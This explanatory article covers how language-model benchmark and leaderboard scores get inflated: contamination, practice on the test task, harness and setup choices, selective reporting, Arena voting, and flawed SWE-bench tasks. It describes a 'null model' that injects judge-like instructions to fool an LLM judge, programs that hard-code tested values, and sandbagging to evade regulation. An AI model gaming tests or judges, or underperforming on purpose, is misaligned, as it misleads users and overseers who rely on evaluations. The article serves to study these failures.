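# Benchmark gaming and evaluation manipulation as seen by researchers on large language models

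## What are benchmarks and leaderboards, and when does raising a score become gaming?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce its own, including answers, essays and working software. Researchers and companies compare these models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Benchmark gaming is the use of methods that raise a score more than they improve the ability it is meant to measure.

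The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in stone used as a reference point for heights. Shared tests in computing are decades older than today's language models. The blog post *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a survey of testing in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), mentions speech recognition tests that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 1986. According to the post, systems took more than 15 years to pass human performance on some classic benchmarks, but only about one year on GLUE, a newer collection of language-understanding tasks.

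### From one question to a ranking

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. For example, GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. An invented question in its style would be: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls remain?" The metric is an exact match with the stored answer, 26, so a model that reasons well but slips to 25 at the end gets no point. The score is the share of questions a model gets right.

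A static leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of test questions. Many static leaderboards cover several tests and need a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule affects how hard the ranking is to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, used the scores of 4,507 models on 24 tasks to calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to lift a given model to first place. The median was 13 tasks under a plain average and 22 under a rule that counts how often a model beats its rivals.

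An arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes instead of scoring them against an answer key. The best-known one, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a user sees two anonymous models' answers side by side and votes for the better one. Suppose someone asks for an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. One answer is four plain sentences, and the other is longer, with a warm opening and a list of tenants' rights. If the user picks the longer one, its model gains a win without anyone checking whether the list of rights is correct.

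Many people act on such rankings without seeing a test question. Researchers need good scores to publish, and Eriksson and colleagues quote a critic who sees a field "where publication depends on numbers and little else". A reviewer can check a claim to the state of the art (SOTA, the best published result on a benchmark so far) far more quickly than they can judge the merit of an idea. Buyers use scores too. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes benchmarks as having grown from researchers' shared tools into publicity tools and a practical basis for deployment decisions. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) include regulators and journalists among those who use scores.

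Companies also advertise their scores to attract investors, and investors have started to fund the rankings themselves. Arena sells model developers and other firms detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. Constantin reports that this business reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October its backers valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

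### Gaming, honest error and the badly built test

The phrase "to the same degree" is the most important part of the definition of gaming. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises from 60 to 80 after an update, while its score on fresh questions of the same kind rises from 60 to 65. Five points of the benchmark gain are ordinary improvement. Gaming is only one possible explanation for the other fifteen.

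Gordienko and colleagues define benchmark gaming differently, as strategic action to improve the leaderboard position of a specific model. Taken literally, that would include building a better model. A definition that compares score with ability excludes such honest progress. Evaluation manipulation is gaming that interferes with how a test is run, scored, voted on or reported. Organising votes for a model on an arena leaderboard is evaluation manipulation, whereas training a model on the test questions is only benchmark gaming, because it leaves the test procedure unchanged. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, falls outside both terms because it lowers the score. Eriksson and colleagues still discuss it alongside gaming, since a developer might understate a model's abilities to escape safety regulation.

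Honest error can raise or lower a score. The harness (the prompts, tools and software around a model while it is tested) might fail to recognise "26 rolls" as 26 and mark a correct answer wrong. Small changes in prompt wording or formatting can also shift results, and some differences between models are noise. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language model benchmarks in which at most ten involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. On a benchmark with neither, a one-point lead may be noise. Error starts to become gaming when a developer notices a mistake that improves its model's score and leaves it uncorrected.

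A badly built test is a separate problem, and new questions of the same kind will not expose it. A model can do equally well on the old and new questions even if neither set measures the ability in the benchmark's title. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues retell a medical example in which nobody gamed the test. A model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with drains from the training data.

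Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this kind of weakness across the field. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and NLP conferences by keyword and automated screening, then had 29 experts select and code 445 that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of these presented evidence for construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is typical for "harmlessness". Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

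One of their examples involves no bad faith and hardly any carelessness. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions has the same easy numbers, and a high score on it would not predict how a model handles the same mathematics with awkward ones.

The percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also recorded what benchmark authors did, not whether the resulting rankings were wrong, and a test can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. Still, a reader who finds a misleading score has good reason to suspect the test before suspecting the developer. Scores on a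 valid test can also be inflated. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but think that leaked questions have probably helped to raise its scores.

### What Goodhart's law predicts

Much of the worry about gaming rests on an adage from economics. Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, interprets the adage as a prediction that people will abuse and exploit the metrics of scientific evaluation.

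Abuse is only one route to that result. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises, and each has a plausible counterpart on a leaderboard:

- Regressional: a score is part ability and part luck, so the model at the top of a long list has probably had some luck.
- Extremal: a link between score and ability that held for middling models breaks down among the best.
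- Causal: the score and the ability merely went together, and pushing one up leaves the other where it was.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure.

Only the adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves cheating. The harm from any form depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ the discrepancy, and examines how G changes as the threshold for M rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a normally distributed (bell-shaped) discrepancy produces only a very weak version of the law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large gaps are rare but do occur, and measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

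On a leaderboard, good models still end up near the top if every score is off by a few points. But if a handful of models have memorised the answers, those models end up at the top even when most scores are sound. The 2025 paper also describes a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays informative however hard anyone optimises it. Strathern's sentence is therefore a warning that pressure on a measure can make it less informative. It does not imply that developers will cheat or that a targeted score becomes worthless, and it does not quantify the damage.

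*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on a common capability scale, looked for the effects of gaming in real scores and found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting. It estimated models' capabilities once from benchmarks that developers had optimised for and once from benchmarks they had not. The two estimates differed by not much more than estimates from random splits of the benchmarks would. This counts against a large, general inflation of scores on the favoured benchmarks. However, the method would not detect gaming that raised scores on both groups equally, and it could easily miss gaming that affected only a few of the many models.

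### Four hard cases

Whether a higher score counts as gaming might depend on what the developer intended, whether they concealed what they did, or whether the score became a worse measure of ability. Intent is the hardest of these to establish. Branford and Kraft regard gaming as a serious problem but concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

Gaming a benchmark may not require intent. In the experiments behind *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposed small programs for graphics chips, and a loop kept a new program only if it beat the current one on a fixed set of test configurations. Some winning programs contained a heavily optimized branch for exactly the values under test and another branch for everything else that was slow or wrong. The loop selected programs by their score, with no aim of deceiving anyone.

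Concealment can damage trust in a result even without proof that the score was inflated. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model with a FrontierMath score in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep the partnership secret until that release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the questions. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take the score on trust and did not know they had a reason to question it.

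Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them. Developers train on huge collections of web text, which can include published tests. Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when everyone acts in good faith. It can greatly affect scores. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted on the programming contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of those posted later.

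The developer's intent doesn't matter to someone choosing a model, because the score is unreliable either way. Intent can matter for assigning blame, but researchers differ on whether to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. Gordienko and colleagues use "benchmark-specific training" only for deliberate inclusion of test data, while Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, treat accidental leaks and deliberate injection as one flaw. Accidental contamination can sensibly be called an error, but it becomes gaming once the developer knows about it and publishes the score without a warning. Disclosure is far from routine. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on overlap between training and test data.

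A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train on hundreds of thousands of similar ones. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". Gordienko and colleagues distinguish it from contamination but discuss both as gaming. Branford and Kraft are harsher, describing training examples chosen to resemble SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, as implicit gaming with effects close to memorisation, though they present this as a common assumption about developers rather than a measurement.

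Whether training for a benchmark counts as gaming depends on how far the practice carries over to new problems. Intent does not help much in deciding, because nearly all training aims to make a model good at something. A model that trains on thousands of software bugs and then repairs unfamiliar ones has improved. If it has only learned the format of the test, its score overstates its ability. Disclosure also matters, apart from honesty, because when one model has practised and its rival has not, the ranking partly compares their preparation.

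**Tuning a model to please voters.** An arena leaderboard ranks models by voters' preferences, so a developer who makes answers more pleasing has, in one sense, improved what the leaderboard measures. The ranking becomes misleading when a buyer reads it as a guide to accuracy or general competence. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites an analysis by Shivalika Singh and colleagues in which access to arena data raised performance on arena-style prompts by up to 112%, without corresponding gains on outside benchmarks.

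Whether this case counts as gaming also depends on the tuning's effect, but that effect has to be judged against a stated ability. The tuning is legitimate if the claim is that people prefer these answers, but it is gaming if the claim is that this is the most capable model. Gordienko and colleagues cite Singh's work as an account of systematic gaming, which makes sense if the broader claim is being made, but much less if it is the narrower one.

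Selective disclosure means testing several versions or settings and publishing only the best result. Trying many settings is normal engineering, but choosing the winner by its test score biases the reported result. If K versions have equal ability and their scores vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best score is expected to exceed the average by σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)], where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. *Hidden Measurement Error* uses this formula to estimate how much a developer could gain on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. For ten versions, the expected maximum is about 1.54, so with a σ of two points the developer gains about three points without any improvement in the model.

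Reporting only the best of several runs becomes gaming when the developer conceals the selection. A reader who knows that a score is the best of ten runs can discount it, and no discount is needed if the developer chose the settings on separate practice data and ran the real test once. Researchers disagree on how harshly to judge developers for not disclosing the selection. Wohnig and colleagues observe that selective reporting often stays within current norms. Branford and Kraft describe Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, as a case of admitted manipulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That goes further than picking a lucky run, because a reader of the combined results would credit one model with a set of scores that no single model had achieved.

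## How can scores on a fixed test be inflated?

If a model has seen some of the test questions during training, the effect on its score depends on how many it saw and how well it would have done on them anyway. Let c be the share of questions that leaked, a the model's accuracy without any leak, and m its accuracy on the leaked questions. Then:

score = (1 − c)a + cm

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has seen a fifth of the questions and gets 95% of those right would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. It would rank above an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65%. The gain is c(m − a), where c is the share of questions seen, m is the accuracy on those questions, and a is the true accuracy. The same leak therefore helps a weak model more than a strong one. Here the gain is seven points, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would gain only one.

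The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. An outsider can tell little about the leak from the score alone, because a leak of half the questions with 74% accuracy on them also gives 67%. A second test can give a minimum size for the leak. If the model scores 60% on new questions of equal difficulty and leakage is the only cause of the gap, at least 17.5% of the old questions must have leaked, because perfect recall would raise accuracy on the leaked questions by only 40 points.

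### Copies, paraphrases and fresh questions

Exact copies of a test are the easiest to find, because anyone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of benchmarking problems, cites work that found popular tests in public text collections that developers commonly train on. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they have to question the model instead. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, in 57% of cases.

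Paraphrased test questions are harder to detect in training data than exact copies. "A cook bakes 12 tins of 8 buns, and 70 are gone by noon. How many are left?" shares almost no wording with the baker question in the previous section, but needs the same steps and has the same answer. A search for matching words would miss it. A search by meaning might find it, but someone would then have to decide how similar is too similar, because any arithmetic textbook contains problems of this form. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Llama 4 gained from paraphrased test questions planted in its training data, but give no evidence that this happened.

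*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of short programming exercises. The study found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the exercises most like the training data and on those least like it. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since the exercises people copy most often are probably also among the easiest.

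A newly written test avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a copy. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. They then tested the same models on both sets. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the strongest models' accuracy fell very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, though the relationship was loose.

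Those models are now obsolete. A rough counterpart from 2026 is the Legal Agent Benchmark, which has both public and held-out tasks. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives a complete-success rate of 19.1% on 1,235 public tasks and 16.7% on 120 held-out ones. The gap could reflect mild inflation, but it isn't good evidence of a leak, because with only 120 held-out tasks the sampling error is more than three points. The held-out run also used a different harness and a lower effort setting, and the model met a larger share of the individual marking criteria there (93.3% against 90.8%). This comparison is a much weaker experiment than GSM1k.

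New questions can end up in training data too. ArXivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers every month. Anthropic used the June 2026 set to test a model whose training data also ran to June 2026, and could not rule out an overlap. A model with web access can also find answers during the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked answers wrong if a review confirmed that the model had retrieved them from such a source.

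These checks can show that a model probably saw a question, but they reveal little about why, because planted paraphrases can leave the same trace as a web page that happens to discuss the test.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its maker's support

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real problem reported in a public software project. The model changes the code to solve it, and hidden tests check the result. Many of the original tasks were unclear or had faulty tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and developers soon adopted the set as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

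OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused slow progress on the benchmark, where the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails.

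OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% of audited tasks that were flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are known to be flawed. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models were already at 81%.

These flaws lower scores on their own, but they also reward leakage, because a model can reproduce a memorized function name that is arbitrary and that it could never have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework used in the task, had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's public release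 notes without seeing SWE-bench. A human expert on Django might know it too, so it is hard to tell contamination from expertise here.

OpenAI then tested for memorisation more directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task, and let it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. One judge model rated each reply for signs of contamination, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three questioned models reproduced reference solutions or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the exact code change when given only a task's identification number.

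This is strong evidence that leaks occurred but weak evidence of their size, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful real-world improvement therefore goes beyond the published figures. OpenAI also had an interest in the matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models, and models from competing companies all showed it too. Many developers train on the public code from which the tasks come, so ordinary data collection is enough to explain the leak.

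OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its tests for memorisation had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete solution. It withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. If that is right, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score about 70%, so at least ten points or so of the top score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Models may also have passed by guessing or remembering requirements that the tasks didn't state.

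Developers kept using both tests. Meta reported results on SWE-bench Verified for its first Muse Spark model after OpenAI had dropped the benchmark, and Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.1 lists SWE-bench Pro first, at 81.2%. Ganhotra notes that the companies knew about the risk. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 had a footnote about evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar one. These footnotes make it hard to accuse the companies of hiding the problem, but they don't let readers correct the scores. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI never published which tasks it had found to be broken.

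### Practising the type of task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured how much training on questions similar to a test's, without any leak of the test itself, affects comparisons between models. To equalize preparation, they gave dozens of openly available models the same extra training on examples relevant to the test before testing them.

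Before the extra training, newer models did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older models built with the same amount of computation, but afterwards the advantage largely disappeared. The newer models had apparently already had more practice with this kind of question, which explained much of what had looked like a better way of building models. The extra training also weakened some claims of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, because smaller models showed the ability too after practice.

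A fresh test in the style of GSM1k would not detect training on the test task, because practice on grade-school word problems also helps with new ones. Equal training does detect it, but outsiders can use this method only on models that the developer lets others train. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. Intent is also hard to infer from the training data, because a company that wants a good coding assistant would buy much the same data as one that wants a high SWE-bench score.

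### Choosing the set-up after seeing the results

A model's score also depends on the harness, even in a multiple-choice exam. Gevers and colleagues cite a study in which minor changes to MMLU moved models up or down the rankings by as many as eight places. In another study they cite, only 20.7% of 212 papers were judged to have controlled such differences well enough for a fair comparison.

The effect can be much larger for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites an experiment in which a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points. In Anthropic's report, Fable 5.1's score on a test of reading specialised charts rose from 42.6% without tools to 86.2% when it could crop the images and analyse them with code.

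Two companies reported different scores on OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark that asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic gave the documents to its Mythos 5 model as extracted text and reported 67.1%. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave them to Fable 5 as images and reported 57.9%. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so most of the nine-point gap probably comes from how the test was set up.

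Allowing more attempts can also inflate a score. If a model has probability p of solving a task, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 30% and five attempts, that is 83%. Real gains are usually smaller because a model fails some tasks every time. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks that Anthropic ran three times, Claude Opus 5 solved 80.6% on an average attempt, 87.0% at least once, and 73.1% all three times. All three statistics are legitimate, but comparing one model's 87.0% with another's average is misleading. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* avoids this confusion by stating that its scores come from single attempts, with no voting among several answers.

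Anthropic's account of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalises changes outside the requested files, shows how easily a developer could choose a test set-up by its score. Fable 5.1 tended to make small unrequested edits at high effort, so its score peaked at medium effort. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits. Anthropic kept the official prompt for its published results, but it quoted the model's peak score of 63.6% at medium effort, next to 64.9% for the older Fable 5 at a much higher setting. If Anthropic had added the instruction without disclosing it, outsiders might have seen a better score without knowing that the prompt had changed.

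Repairing faulty tests can also inflate scores, even when the repairs are honest. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* lists three SWE-bench Verified tasks that Meta fixed because even the reference solution failed the tests. That is a sound reason for a repair, since it does not depend on how Meta's model did. But developers tend to look hardest at the tasks their model failed, so they are more likely to notice a test that wrongly fails a good answer than one that wrongly passes a bad answer.

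An outsider can rerun a published set-up to check whether the score holds, but cannot see which other settings the developer tried and dropped. Without those, the outsider cannot tell whether the developer happened to choose settings that scored well or searched for the ones that scored highest.

### Four launches in one week

In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within a week. Marie compared their scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The companies reported 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These scores came from separate tests with only partly disclosed conditions, so they are not a reliable ranking.

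The public DeepSWE leaderboard uses one harness for every model and runs each configuration four times, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Marie found that Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from that leaderboard but ran its own test of Muse Spark. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reported that Meta's headline score of 75.4% also came from a "max reasoning" setting that customers could not yet use, because Meta was still holding it back for safety tests.

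Two companies can report very different scores for the same model. The figures below are from Anthropic's report and the launch page for Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of a desktop computer.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6 | 46.7 |
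| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 75.4 | 68.3 |

Meta's reported score for Opus 5 on AutomationBench is almost twice Anthropic's, even though Anthropic makes the model and has an incentive to report a high score. Anthropic's score comes from the benchmark's private question set, and Meta may have used another set or a different harness. For OSWorld, Anthropic used a corrected version of the tasks from August 2026 and warned that earlier results were not comparable.

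Comparing scores across the two tables can reverse a ranking. On AutomationBench, Meta's table puts Muse Spark 1.3 slightly behind Opus 5, and Anthropic's puts Opus 5 behind Fable 5.1, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is ahead of Muse Spark. But Muse Spark appears to have a huge lead if its 49.6 in Meta's table is compared with Fable 5.1's 31.4 in Anthropic's.

Scores can be reproducible when the set-up stays the same. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3% and the public leaderboard listed it at 51.8%, both using Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. The leaderboard's 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, came from OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. Because the harnesses differed, it is unclear how much of the 15-point difference is due to the models.

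The rule for counting successes can change a score by several points. Fable 5.1 has safeguards that pass some requests to an older model. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 if tasks completed with the older model's help count as successes, and 79.03% if they don't.

Anyone can find these discrepancies by comparing two launch pages, but they are poor evidence of bad faith. Marie sees nothing improper in reusing published scores, but objects to comparing a carefully tuned new model with rivals' older or less favourable results. Meta acknowledged for the first Muse Spark that its agent set-up might not suit other companies' models. When it had both a rival's reported score and one from its own tests, its general rule was to print the higher one. That policy works against Meta's interest, but the scores in the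 table still come from different experiments.

### Choosing which results to show

A company can also mislead with accurate scores by leaving out the bad ones. Suppose two equally good models take ten benchmarks, and each has an even chance of winning any one of them. The probability that a given model wins at least three is 1 − 56/1024, or about 95%, so its developer can nearly always publish a chart of three benchmarks that the model won.

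Private benchmarks give developers even more freedom. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra objects that the company gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe what was in the test. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure, although a private test's questions are less likely to leak.

Selection can also happen while a benchmark is being built. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This artificially lowers those five models' scores and makes any newcomer look better by comparison, even if the organisers don't favour a particular company.

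Readers can look for benchmarks that a company reported at its last launch and has since dropped. A dropped benchmark is at best a clue that the new model did badly, because the company might also have dropped it for no longer working, which is the reason OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Readers would need the unpublished results to tell which reason applied.

### Fooling an automatic judge

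Many newer benchmarks ask for essays, reports or advice, which have no single right answer. Developers often use another language model to mark the responses. Any automatic marking rule can have loopholes, and simple rules had them long before language models did the marking. Gevers and colleagues cite a 2019 study of tests in which a system had to rephrase a sentence. In many of these tests, repeating the original sentence raised the score.

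When a language model is the judge, a model can score highly without answering any questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The reply contained text formatted like the judge's instructions, so the judge misread which part was the answer and what it was supposed to compare. The null model had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

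Anyone reading the replies could tell that the manipulation was deliberate, which is rare. Ordinary training would not produce a model that ignores every question and addresses the judge. Someone really trying to cheat would presumably be subtler and mix the trick into plausible answers.

A model can also gain marks without any trick, by writing longer answers. HealthBench Professional uses a judge model to check answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% on it, but 62.1% after an adjustment that penalises length. An outsider can measure the length of the answers, but cannot tell whether the developer trained the model to please judges or to be thorough, which some doctors may want.

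The choice of judge also affects scores. DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, but that model is no longer available. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6 instead and warned that changing the judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points. The systems kept the same order in the tests behind that estimate, so one judge's rankings may still be informative even though its scores cannot be compared with another judge's.

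## How can a leaderboard built on human votes be manipulated?

Users of an arena leaderboard write their own questions and judge the answers themselves, so there is no answer key to leak and no automatic judge to fool. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why researchers have adopted arenas. But a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or train on the kinds of questions users ask. Anyone can also cast dishonest votes.

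### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of one-on-one contests. Each model gets a score R. On the scale that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

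The 10 and the 400 come from Elo, the chess rating system, which Arena used at first. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-ranked model should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) is 0.64. With a lead of 10 points, it should win 51.4%.

Arena fits all the scores at once, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. This method accounts for the strength of each opponent, whereas a plain win rate would reward a model for facing weak ones. It can also compare two models that have never faced each other, through opponents they share. The drawback is that a vote can also change the scores of models that weren't in the battle. For example, if model B starts losing to model C, model A's earlier wins over B count for less.

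Honest votes can also be biased and need correcting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to its leaderboard calculation to correct for each bias.

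### The Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the model on the Arena leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one people could download. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to Arena and promised to tighten their rules.

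Even as a measure of popularity, the score was misleading, because voters had judged one model and users received another.

Many outside testers also could not reproduce Meta's scores on other benchmarks, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed such gaps to differences between cloud services. Those differences might explain why the same model did worse on one service than on another, but they cannot explain why the model on Arena was a different one.

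LeCun later admitted, in an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving Meta, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI work in general, but his account of the use of different models fits what Arena had already said.

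### Testing many versions in private

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of giving a few large companies systematic advantages. They combined records of 2 million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and some had submitted models to it themselves. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed users a Cohere model less often than proprietary rivals. They disclose all this, and the paper was later accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but the conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at the disputed figures.

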